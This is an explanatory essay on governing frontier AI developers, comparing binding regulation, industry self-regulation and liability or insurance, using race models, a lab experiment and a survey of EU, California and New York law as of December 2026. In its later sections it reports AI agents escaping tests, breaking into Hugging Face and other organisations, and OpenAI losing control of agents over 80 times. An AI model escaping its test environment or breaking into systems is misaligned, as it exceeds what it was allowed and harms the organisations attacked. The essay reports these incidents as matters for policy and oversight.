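# Regulation, self-regulation and incentives for AI development compared

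## Three ways to govern AI developers

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. AI governance matters because AI could become transformative, meaning capable enough to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did.

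There are three main ways to influence how AI developers behave. Under regulation, a public authority sets rules and enforces them by law. Under self-regulation, companies or their associations write, check and enforce standards themselves. Incentive-based mechanisms, such as liability, insurance, taxes and subsidies, leave the decision to the developer but change its costs and rewards. All three face the same difficulty with AI, which is that a developer may believe that being careful will let a less careful rival take the lead.

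### A release decision

Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a model when its staff discover, in the last round of tests, that the model can break into the control systems of power plants with very little human help. Retraining it and adding safeguards would take three months. A younger rival with few customers to lose is about to release a model of similar strength, and nobody outside that company knows how carefully it has tested its model. The developer can delay, or it can release the model now and patch it later.

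If a law forbids the release of any model with this capability until certain safeguards are in place, the developer has little choice but to hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, it faces a fine or an order to withdraw it. The rival has to wait too, provided that the law covers it and its model has the same capability.

An industry standard might contain the same words. The companies might have agreed last year not to release such a model without those safeguards. Under the standard, though, the developer's own staff, or perhaps a committee of the industry association, decide whether the test result crosses the threshold. If the developer releases the model anyway, other members may protest and some customers may leave, but no official can stop the release. The developer also has to guess whether the rival will keep its promise, if the rival ever made one.

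Under a liability rule, a developer is free to release a model, but if an attacker later uses it to black out a city, the victims can sue the developer for the damage. The developer therefore has to estimate how much the risk could cost, and its insurer, if it has one, will want to see the test results before renewing the policy. Releasing the model can be the sensible choice if harm is unlikely and delay would be very expensive. The rule deliberately leaves that judgment to the developer because the developer has the test results.

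Real developers face decisions of this kind. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported at the end of November that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. This is much what one would expect from a company that feared being at a disadvantage if it alone were cautious. Less flattering explanations are also possible. Buckweitz and Noam (2024), in *Overcoming the Problems of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, suspected that technology leaders who called for caution had mixed motives, including a desire for rules that would hamper new entrants more than incumbents and for regulatory shelter from unknown liabilities.

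### Who sets the standard, who checks, and what follows a breach

The vocabulary of regulation is confusing. *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), published in The Regulatory Review by Cary Coglianese, a professor of law at the University of Pennsylvania, tries to clarify it by breaking every regulatory tool into a regulator, a target, a command and a consequence. Regulation and self-regulation differ only in who the regulator is. Government agencies and industry bodies can both write either rigid or loose technical requirements.

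For frontier AI, the target is nearly always the same few companies. Checking compliance deserves more attention than Coglianese gave it. He noted that the body that makes a rule usually enforces it too, but in AI different bodies often do these two jobs. For example, a government may set a requirement and then rely on the developer's own tests to learn whether the developer has met it. The approaches can therefore be compared mainly by asking three questions.

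| | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A legislature or public agency | The agency, or a body that it approves | Fines, orders to stop, loss of permission to sell |
| Self-regulation | The company or its association | The company's staff, the association, or an auditor that the company hires | Lost reputation, lost contracts, pressure from other members |
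| Incentive-based mechanism | Often nobody in advance; a court, insurer or tax law sets a price | Insurers before any harm, courts after it, tax authorities throughout | A bill that grows with the risk or the harm |

The self-regulation row follows *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, which also raises a problem for the middle column. It compares four governance scenarios and ranks industry self-regulation as the weakest, partly because three technical verification methods are ineffective there. These include hardware-based confirmation of which software is running and cryptographic proofs about a model's computation. Such evidence is credible only if a trusted third party backs it, and companies that certify themselves have no such party. The finding is almost true by definition, because the scenario excludes an independent certifier, but it does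 identify that absence as the weakness. An independent verifier, an outside body that checks a developer's conduct or models against a standard, would remove this objection without changing who writes the standard.

The boundary around incentive-based mechanisms is more a matter of convention. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) describes market-based mechanisms as ones that use market signals instead of specific commands. Coglianese would still classify an emissions tax as regulation, as a rule with an unusual consequence. The tax charges for every additional unit of pollution, whereas a typical fine is one lump sum regardless of the size of the breach. A separate category is still useful for AI because a price leaves the developer free to decide whether to release a system, while a prohibition does not.

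### Most real systems are mixtures

These approaches rarely occur in pure form. *Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control?*, an article on environmental policy, criticized the debate for shrinking to a choice between strict "command and control", in which government prescribes conduct and punishes violations, and self-regulation with no state involvement, although most of the available policies lie between the two.

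Laws on releasing a model can leave more or less to the developer. A legislature could name the exact safeguard the developer must install. It could set only a result, for instance that the model must fail nearly every attempted intrusion in a standard test, and leave the method open. Or it could require the developer to write and follow its own safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. This last option is regulation if judged by who imposes the duty, but self-regulation if judged by who writes the rules.

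*Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), from Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, places the United States near the hands-off end of this range, China at the opposite end, and the European Union between them. It describes the EU's approach as co-regulation, in which officials and companies adjust the rules together as new harms appear. This comparison reflects the situation in September 2024 and simplifies it a good deal, since American states were already passing their own AI laws.

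Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) argue in *Smart Regulation* that, in most circumstances, combining several policy instruments works better than relying on one, and that businesses and non-governmental organisations should help regulate. Even Buckweitz and Noam, who expect little from self-regulation, give it a role in filling in the details of government rules. In a mixed arrangement, public authorities set goals or penalties, and private bodies do some of the rule-writing or checking. Such arrangements can still fail. If an agency can impose a huge fine but learns about dangerous capabilities only from the developer's own reports, the fine is effective only to the extent that those reports are reliable.

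### Why a careful developer might still ship

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a three-month delay costs the developer $200 million in lost sales and another $400 million because customers sign with the rival and stay there. Shipping now carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage to other people and costs the developer $5 billion in lost business. The expected loss from shipping now is then $500 million for everybody else and $50 million for the developer.

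That $500 million is an externality, a cost that one party imposes on others and so leaves out of its own calculation. The developer weighs $600 million against $50 million and ships. If both companies waited, the world would give up a little over $200 million in sales and avoid an expected loss of at least $550 million. The worse outcome can happen even if everyone involved is well-meaning and competent.

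The $400 million is competitive pressure, the expected loss of market share, funding or technical lead that makes a developer reluctant to slow down or spend on safety. If a rival releases a model with the same dangerous capability, the danger exists whether or not the careful developer waits. By waiting, the careful developer gives up $600 million and makes the world very little safer. A developer that sincerely wants safety can therefore conclude that it should release its model.

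A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor at once, so obeying it puts none of them behind. Under such a rule the rival has to wait too, which cuts the developer's cost of waiting by $400 million, to $200 million. The developer already expects to lose $50 million by shipping, so an expected penalty of a little over $150 million is enough to make waiting the better choice. If the law didn't apply to the rival, the expected penalty would have to be more than $550 million.

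The other approaches look different in the same arithmetic:

- An industry standard also removes the $400 million if the rival keeps to it, but then damage to the developer's reputation has to supply the missing $150 million.
- Liability for the full damage puts the $500 million back on the developer's books, for a total of $550 million. That is plenty if the developer expects the rival to wait, and just too little if it expects the rival to ship.

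The outcome in the liability case depends entirely on a guess about someone else, even though the courts in this example collect the full damages. Different figures would give different answers, and no one knows the real figures.

Buckweitz and Noam describe a paradox in which the people most worried about AI are also building it fastest. Their evidence is mostly incidents reported in the press. After ChatGPT's success, for example, a Microsoft manager told employees that it would be "an absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things that could be fixed later. From such cases they conclude that companies are unlikely to restrain themselves, and probably could not if they tried. The claim that they probably could not is too strong, given that Anthropic has since delayed a training run. But we can't tell from one delay how long a company can hold out while others continue.

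Critics outside the industry often treat the two problems as one. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for liability, regulation and an end to race dynamics "whose costs are borne by the American people". But a remedy for one problem may not address the other. A liability rule can make a company pay for its externality and still leave it afraid of its rival, while a pact among companies can ease the rivalry without addressing the harm to outsiders.

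### What is different about transformative AI

Governments have long dealt with externalities, above all pollution. The choice is harder for AI partly because the harm could be so large. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that, after a catastrophic AI incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover such exposure, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence that ordinary means of compensation can cover only so much harm.

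Some mistakes would also be hard to undo, and compensation is a poor substitute for preventing permanent damage. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one it has published for anyone to download. The Stanford programme points out that companies and governments can do little about a model once it has been published this way.

Insurers and regulators also lack precedents. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and regulators usually write rules after learning from accidents what to forbid. Neither has a record of catastrophes caused by transformative AI, and experts disagree about whether some of the feared ones, such as a system escaping human control, are plausible. The Stanford programme argues that governments cannot wait for complete information, because by then it may be too late to change course. Buckweitz and Noam worry instead that rules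 written today may soon be irrelevant or hold back useful innovation, and that rules tend to grow beyond their original purpose. The disagreement is largely about whether people could survive the first serious accident and learn from it. If they could, a late rule based on experience is probably better than an early one based on guesses.

The people who know most about the danger work for the companies that gain from release. The Stanford programme notes that expertise sits mostly in the private sector and that governments often lack the staff to design and enforce a regime. In the release decision, the developer's own testers found the flaw, and for some days they may be the only people who know of it. Developers' expertise is the best argument for letting them write the standards, but because they also gain from release, there is reason to doubt that they alone should do the checking.

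### Where things stood in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Some American states also have binding AI laws, with Connecticut among the latest (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At the federal level, the United States relies on the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Duball reported that the government announced no enforcement mechanism for it. Liability and insurance for catastrophic harm remain mostly untried. In the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of one AI insurer says that no one sells cover on the scale the largest developers want.

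## How competition weakens the motive for safety

The release decision depended on invented figures and one developer's guess about one rival. Game theorists have built general models of such decisions, in which each developer picks the amount of care that serves it best given what the others pick. Later papers on AI races often cite a short report from Oxford, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

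In one model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which is worth zero to every team, including the winner. If the AI works, the value to a losing team ranges from that of a disaster to that of winning, depending on a parameter called enmity. At enmity 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

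A team that reduces its safety a little becomes slightly more likely to win and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and µ is the top of the capability range. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team is fully safe. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, both teams are fully safe. With five teams at full enmity, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

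The teams in this model have a strong reason to avoid a disaster, since they would lose everything in it too. They still cut safety because a careful team gives up some of its chance of winning, and part of that chance goes to a rival it doesn't want to win.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the example above rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams can see each other's capabilities. The leader then knows how large its lead is and limits its precautions to what that lead allows. Teams that know they are evenly matched take almost no precautions.

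### When disaster strikes only the careless

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reduces developers' choice to safe or unsafe conduct and examines which one spreads. Developers race through a number of rounds for a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. Developers also earn some income from products in each round.

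Suppose s is 1.5 and the race is short enough that the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. The cost of safety work and the loss of one round's income after being caught then matter little compared with finishing late. The table shows a developer's expected payoff when p is 0.6. The prize counts as 1 and is divided by the length of the race, so a prize won in two-thirds of the time counts as 1.5.

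| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, yet two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get only 0.3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

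Two safe developers do better as a group than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is about 0.33. To find out what developers would actually do, Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe conduct wins out in that population when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. The same threshold applies to a single developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

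The two thresholds divide the range of risk into three zones:

- **Above 0.78**, disaster is so likely that developers choose safety by themselves. Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone.
- **Between 0.33 and 0.78** lies the dilemma zone, where all developers would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe conduct prevails.
- **Below 0.33**, in what they call the innovation zone, speed is better even for the developers as a group, because the prize comes so much sooner.

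The dilemma zone contains two different problems. Below a p of about 0.67, a developer gains from cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival won't. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it would stay safe if it were sure its rival would too. At p = 0.7, cutting corners against a safe rival brings 0.45, while staying safe brings 0.5. A credible promise might be enough in that upper band, but not below it.

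Han and colleagues included developers that start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the last round, so a rival that skips safety faces retaliation. In a short race, these copycats make no difference to the thresholds, because they have already fallen behind by the time they react. In a long race, most of the money comes from products along the way, and copycats do much better. Developers in the model can then be more cautious than is good for them as a group. Frontier AI resembles both kinds of race, since developers continually sell products and some also expect a decisive prize.

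The model's key assumption is that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a supplement, where a disaster also takes away some or all of a safe rival's payoff. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same, because a safe developer that has already lost the race has little payoff left to lose.

Neither version of the model counts losses to people outside the race. If outsiders lose ten times as much as the developer, as in the release decision, the risk threshold above which safety is better for everyone together falls from 0.33 to about 0.03. The upper threshold stays at 0.78, because outsiders' losses don't affect the developers' choices. Nearly all of the innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma. The warning by Han and colleagues that regulation could do harm at low risk therefore holds only if the developers bear most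 of the damage. Later versions of the model add sanctions and rewards.

### When a catastrophe would ruin everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) found that developers still have a strong incentive to race even if a catastrophe would destroy all of them, leaving nobody to profit from a careless win.

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the final value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that reaches the end of the takeoff sooner is more likely to win it.

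Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, so in the baseline a month of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts one more month of delay, and calls this amount the hurdle. Under a common rule, the hurdle is simply r, the monthly discount rate. With r = 0.25%, the labs would accept another month for any cut in risk above 0.25%. (Strictly, these percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.)

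For labs that race, the hurdle is

Nr + k(N − 1)q

where N is the number of labs, k is the contest sensitivity (how much a head start improves a lab's odds) and q is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan's baseline has three labs, k = 0.075 and q = 0.5.

The first term comes from the externality among the labs. If one of the three speeds up, it alone gets its money sooner, but all three bear the added risk. Because it ignores the two-thirds of the expected loss that falls on its rivals, it will wait only if waiting reduces the risk by 0.75% a month, three times what it would require if it counted their losses too.

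The second term comes from the prize. With k = 0.075, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. The prize term adds 7.5 percentage points to the monthly hurdle, bringing it to about 8.3%. The term disappears under a common rule, because delaying every lab by a month leaves their odds unchanged.

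The racing hurdle is thus 33 times as high as the common one. In the baseline, racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs would nearly stop capability research, reducing it to 0.06% of computing power. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

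These figures are illustrative. The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and chose k to produce that result. The 8.3% is therefore the incentive that would be needed to explain such a fast race, and nobody has measured it in the market.

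When Gan lowered the 75% to 25% and refitted the model, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common hurdle. If that figure is below roughly 12%, no value of k reproduces the assumed race. The direction of the result is more robust than its size, but it still depends on the assumption that going slower makes AI safer. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

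The model also shows the effect of removing only one of the two forces. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the baseline risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If each lab instead took full account of the danger its own research adds, but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall only to 33%. These figures quantify the earlier point that liability can leave a company afraid of its rival. The externality accounts for a larger share of the gap at the lower risk level, a little more than half on average.

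Gan found one other way to remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Rivals that would both rather stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and tries to explain why an enforceable agreement is so hard to achieve.

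In one model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. Each firm then needs assurance that its rival will stop more than a penalty for continuing, much like developers in the upper part of Han's dilemma zone.

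If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the race always ends at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, the first to stop falls behind for a long time. Both firms may then keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain in this model.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, but their result concerns a different kind of information. If a developer knows how strong its rival is, it can work out how far it must cut safety to compete. If it knows that the rival has stopped, it can safely stop too. An audit that reveals both could therefore increase or reduce safety. However, Fudenberg and Koh also find that when firms are not sure their rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can make each wait for the other to stop first.

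### More competitors

In most of these models, the race becomes more dangerous as more developers join. In the model by Han and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33. Almost any risk worth avoiding then falls in the dilemma zone. With more teams, at least one is more likely to cut corners on safety, and a single team that does so can take the prize from all the careful ones.

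In Gan's model, the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan assumes here that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given pace of research, so the increase comes entirely from changed incentives. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

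In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical market size, the firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving a firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

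Armstrong and colleagues describe an exception in which adding teams lowers the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams gamble with safety. When skill matters enough, having more teams makes a weak one less likely to win. Such secrecy seems a poor description of frontier AI, where developers publish test scores and customers can try rival models side by side.

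If having fewer competitors makes AI development safer, mergers should help. Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both discuss this option. It conflicts with the usual aim of competition policy, which is to keep a few firms from controlling a market. Gan's model doesn't include consumer prices, so it can't be used to estimate what the public would pay for the added safety.

### Two people in a laboratory race

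There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-person version. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

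*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models as players, describes the rest of the rules. The leader at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could then lose everything in a random draw. The chance of that loss grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who finished behind kept the points from the rounds and never faced the draw.

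The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and those who showed a dislike of risk in a separate test were no more careful than the others. The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest regression. They were less likely to choose it when they were ahead, but that effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

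The payoffs reward copying an unsafe opponent, so participants may have done it because they noticed this rather than out of fear. Suppose that both players stick to one action for nine rounds, the average length, and that the maximum risk is 60%. Against a Safe opponent, a player can expect 59 points from playing Safe and about 49 from playing Unsafe. Against an Unsafe opponent, the player can expect about 5 points from Safe and about 27 from Unsafe. A player who is behind is also less likely to face the draw, which makes Unsafe less risky for them.

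A more basic limit is that every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful with less competition or none. Its results do fit the idea that a rival's conduct matters more than a player's own attitude to risk, as one would expect from the models.

### Where markets reward safety

Customers have little influence in these models. In Han and colleagues' model, they abandon a product for a round if they find out it is unsafe, and in Gan's, they don't affect the labs' payoffs. Yet many companies spend money on safety because their customers want it. A market rewards safety when buyers would suffer from a failure and can tell which product is safer. A bank choosing a chatbot cares a lot about whether it leaks account details, and can test for that before signing a contract.

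*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of demand. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, which use it to serve their customers. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancellations. An accident loses the agency money or harms its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

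In this setting, competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense. If five agencies compete and their products are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in accident costs is about 2.3 times as valuable to the agency that makes it as to the industry as a whole. Business stealing also speeds up the race in Gan's model, but here the agencies steal business by being safer.

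More competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the agencies' profits and sales, and with them the return on safety spending. In some ranges of Tsoy's model, total investment therefore falls as competition grows.

The provider is in a weaker position. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it negotiates fees with each one separately and captures only part of the value. It may therefore invest too little in safety, even when the agencies together would pay for more. Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, although they also sell directly to the public.

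Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophic risk. This matters because the market's reward for safety depends on who gets hurt. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers. It has much less reason to pay for a model that can't help someone black out a city, since most of the victims would never have dealt with the agency or its supplier.

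## The case for binding regulation

Customers rarely pay a developer to protect strangers, and a developer that protects them anyway may fall behind one that doesn't. Supporters of regulation conclude that only law can restrain a company that won't hold back voluntarily. They add that a common rule also helps careful companies by removing the competitive disadvantage of being careful. That holds in both the release decision and Gan's model, but only if the rule covers every competitor and all of them obey it.

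Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, saw a clear danger that competitive pressure would lead companies to sell products they hadn't tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She suspected that some of the industry's talk of human extinction was marketing, but thought that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should keep it off the market.

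Law can also force companies to disclose information. The careful developer in the release decision had to guess how well its rival had tested its model. A public authority can demand test results from both companies and punish either one for lying. A legislature also answers to the people an accident would harm, who have no vote in a company or an industry association.

### Developers who ask for rules

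OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, before it passed in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. By 9 September, the company was calling for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

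OpenAI could gain commercially from such rules in several ways. After the hack it had to spend more on safeguards anyway, and a national rule would make its rivals do the same. A single federal standard might replace a growing number of state laws. Compliance costs that a large company can easily afford could deter new competitors. Having met an official standard would also help OpenAI in court after an accident.

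The first of these motives fits OpenAI's response when California sued it over the hack in November. A spokesperson objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified, and said the company wanted safety standards "for the entire industry" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

But a sincere developer that feared its rivals would ask for the same thing. Looking at which rules a company supports is probably more useful than guessing at its motives. A company that only wanted shelter would favour paperwork it already does, and would be less keen on outsiders checking its tests or an agency with the power to stop a release.

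### What the regulator has to know

Binding rules for AI developers take four main forms: licensing, performance standards, required risk-management processes and disclosure duties. These forms differ in how much the regulator has to know.

Under licensing, the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. To decide on a release, the regulator must judge whether the model is safe enough with its safeguards, so it needs people who can run the intrusion tests or at least find the flaws in them. Licensing a training run is harder because the model doesn't exist yet. The regulator has to predict its abilities from earlier models and the planned computing power, or judge only how well the developer can contain the resulting model. However, a training licence also covers the months when a model is dangerous but not yet released.

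Under a performance standard, such as a rule that safeguards must stop 99% of attempted intrusions in a test, the regulator can ignore how the safeguards work. But it needs a sensible pass mark and a test that reflects the real danger. Even 99% may be too low, because an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts would succeed about ten times.

If the law instead requires a risk-management process, the developer must look for dangers, decide in advance what it will do about them, and keep records. The regulator needs to know what competent risk management looks like and whether the company practises it, but doesn't have to choose a pass mark. The weakness is that a developer can faithfully follow a bad plan, such as one that sets its threshold too high to cover breaking into power plants.

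Disclosure duties require the least knowledge from the regulator. The developer must publish its safety policy or report its accidents, and the regulator needs to know only what to ask for and how to spot a false answer. These duties do not block a release, so any pressure on the developer comes from customers, courts, journalists and future legislators.

Most laws so far rely on processes and disclosure, partly because governments lack expertise. California chose this approach deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, gives public bodies the power to verify what companies claim, and is meant to produce evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable start, but in the meantime a developer can satisfy much of the law by following rules it wrote itself.

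### The rules in force

| | Who must comply? | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Documentation and copyright rules for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for systemic-risk models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
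| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

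The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider must prepare technical documents, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, respect copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and intrusion. Releasing such a model under an open licence doesn't exempt the provider.

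Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. If they don't comply, the Commission can fine them, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission's AI Office used its new powers for the first time in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

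In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had both broken into other organisations during tests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who said the proceedings could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

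The case may depend on whether the Act applies to tests, since it contains exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If it doesn't cover such tests, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after some of the most dangerous work is over.

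California had a similar gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the narrower law didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. Under SB 53 as signed, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and breaking into a computer platform doesn't usually kill or injure anyone.

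The state therefore turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

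The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has published detailed reports and is working constructively with the department. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are accurate, legal pressure revealed a pattern that one public incident would not have shown, though a well-funded company could still withhold most of the details.

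New York's law will start with the same basic approach as the laws in California and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What a fine has to outweigh

A developer with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion under the AI Act. If it expects a 50% chance of detection, that maximum fine amounts to an expected penalty of only €600 million. This would have been just enough in the release decision, where a developer whose rival was free to ship would wait only if the expected penalty was at least about 550 million.

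If shipping early would instead win customers worth €2 billion, the developer gains by breaking the rule. At the same odds of detection, the fine would have to exceed €4 billion, or 10% of turnover, to deter it. A company may also expect to be fined less than the cap and to pay years later.

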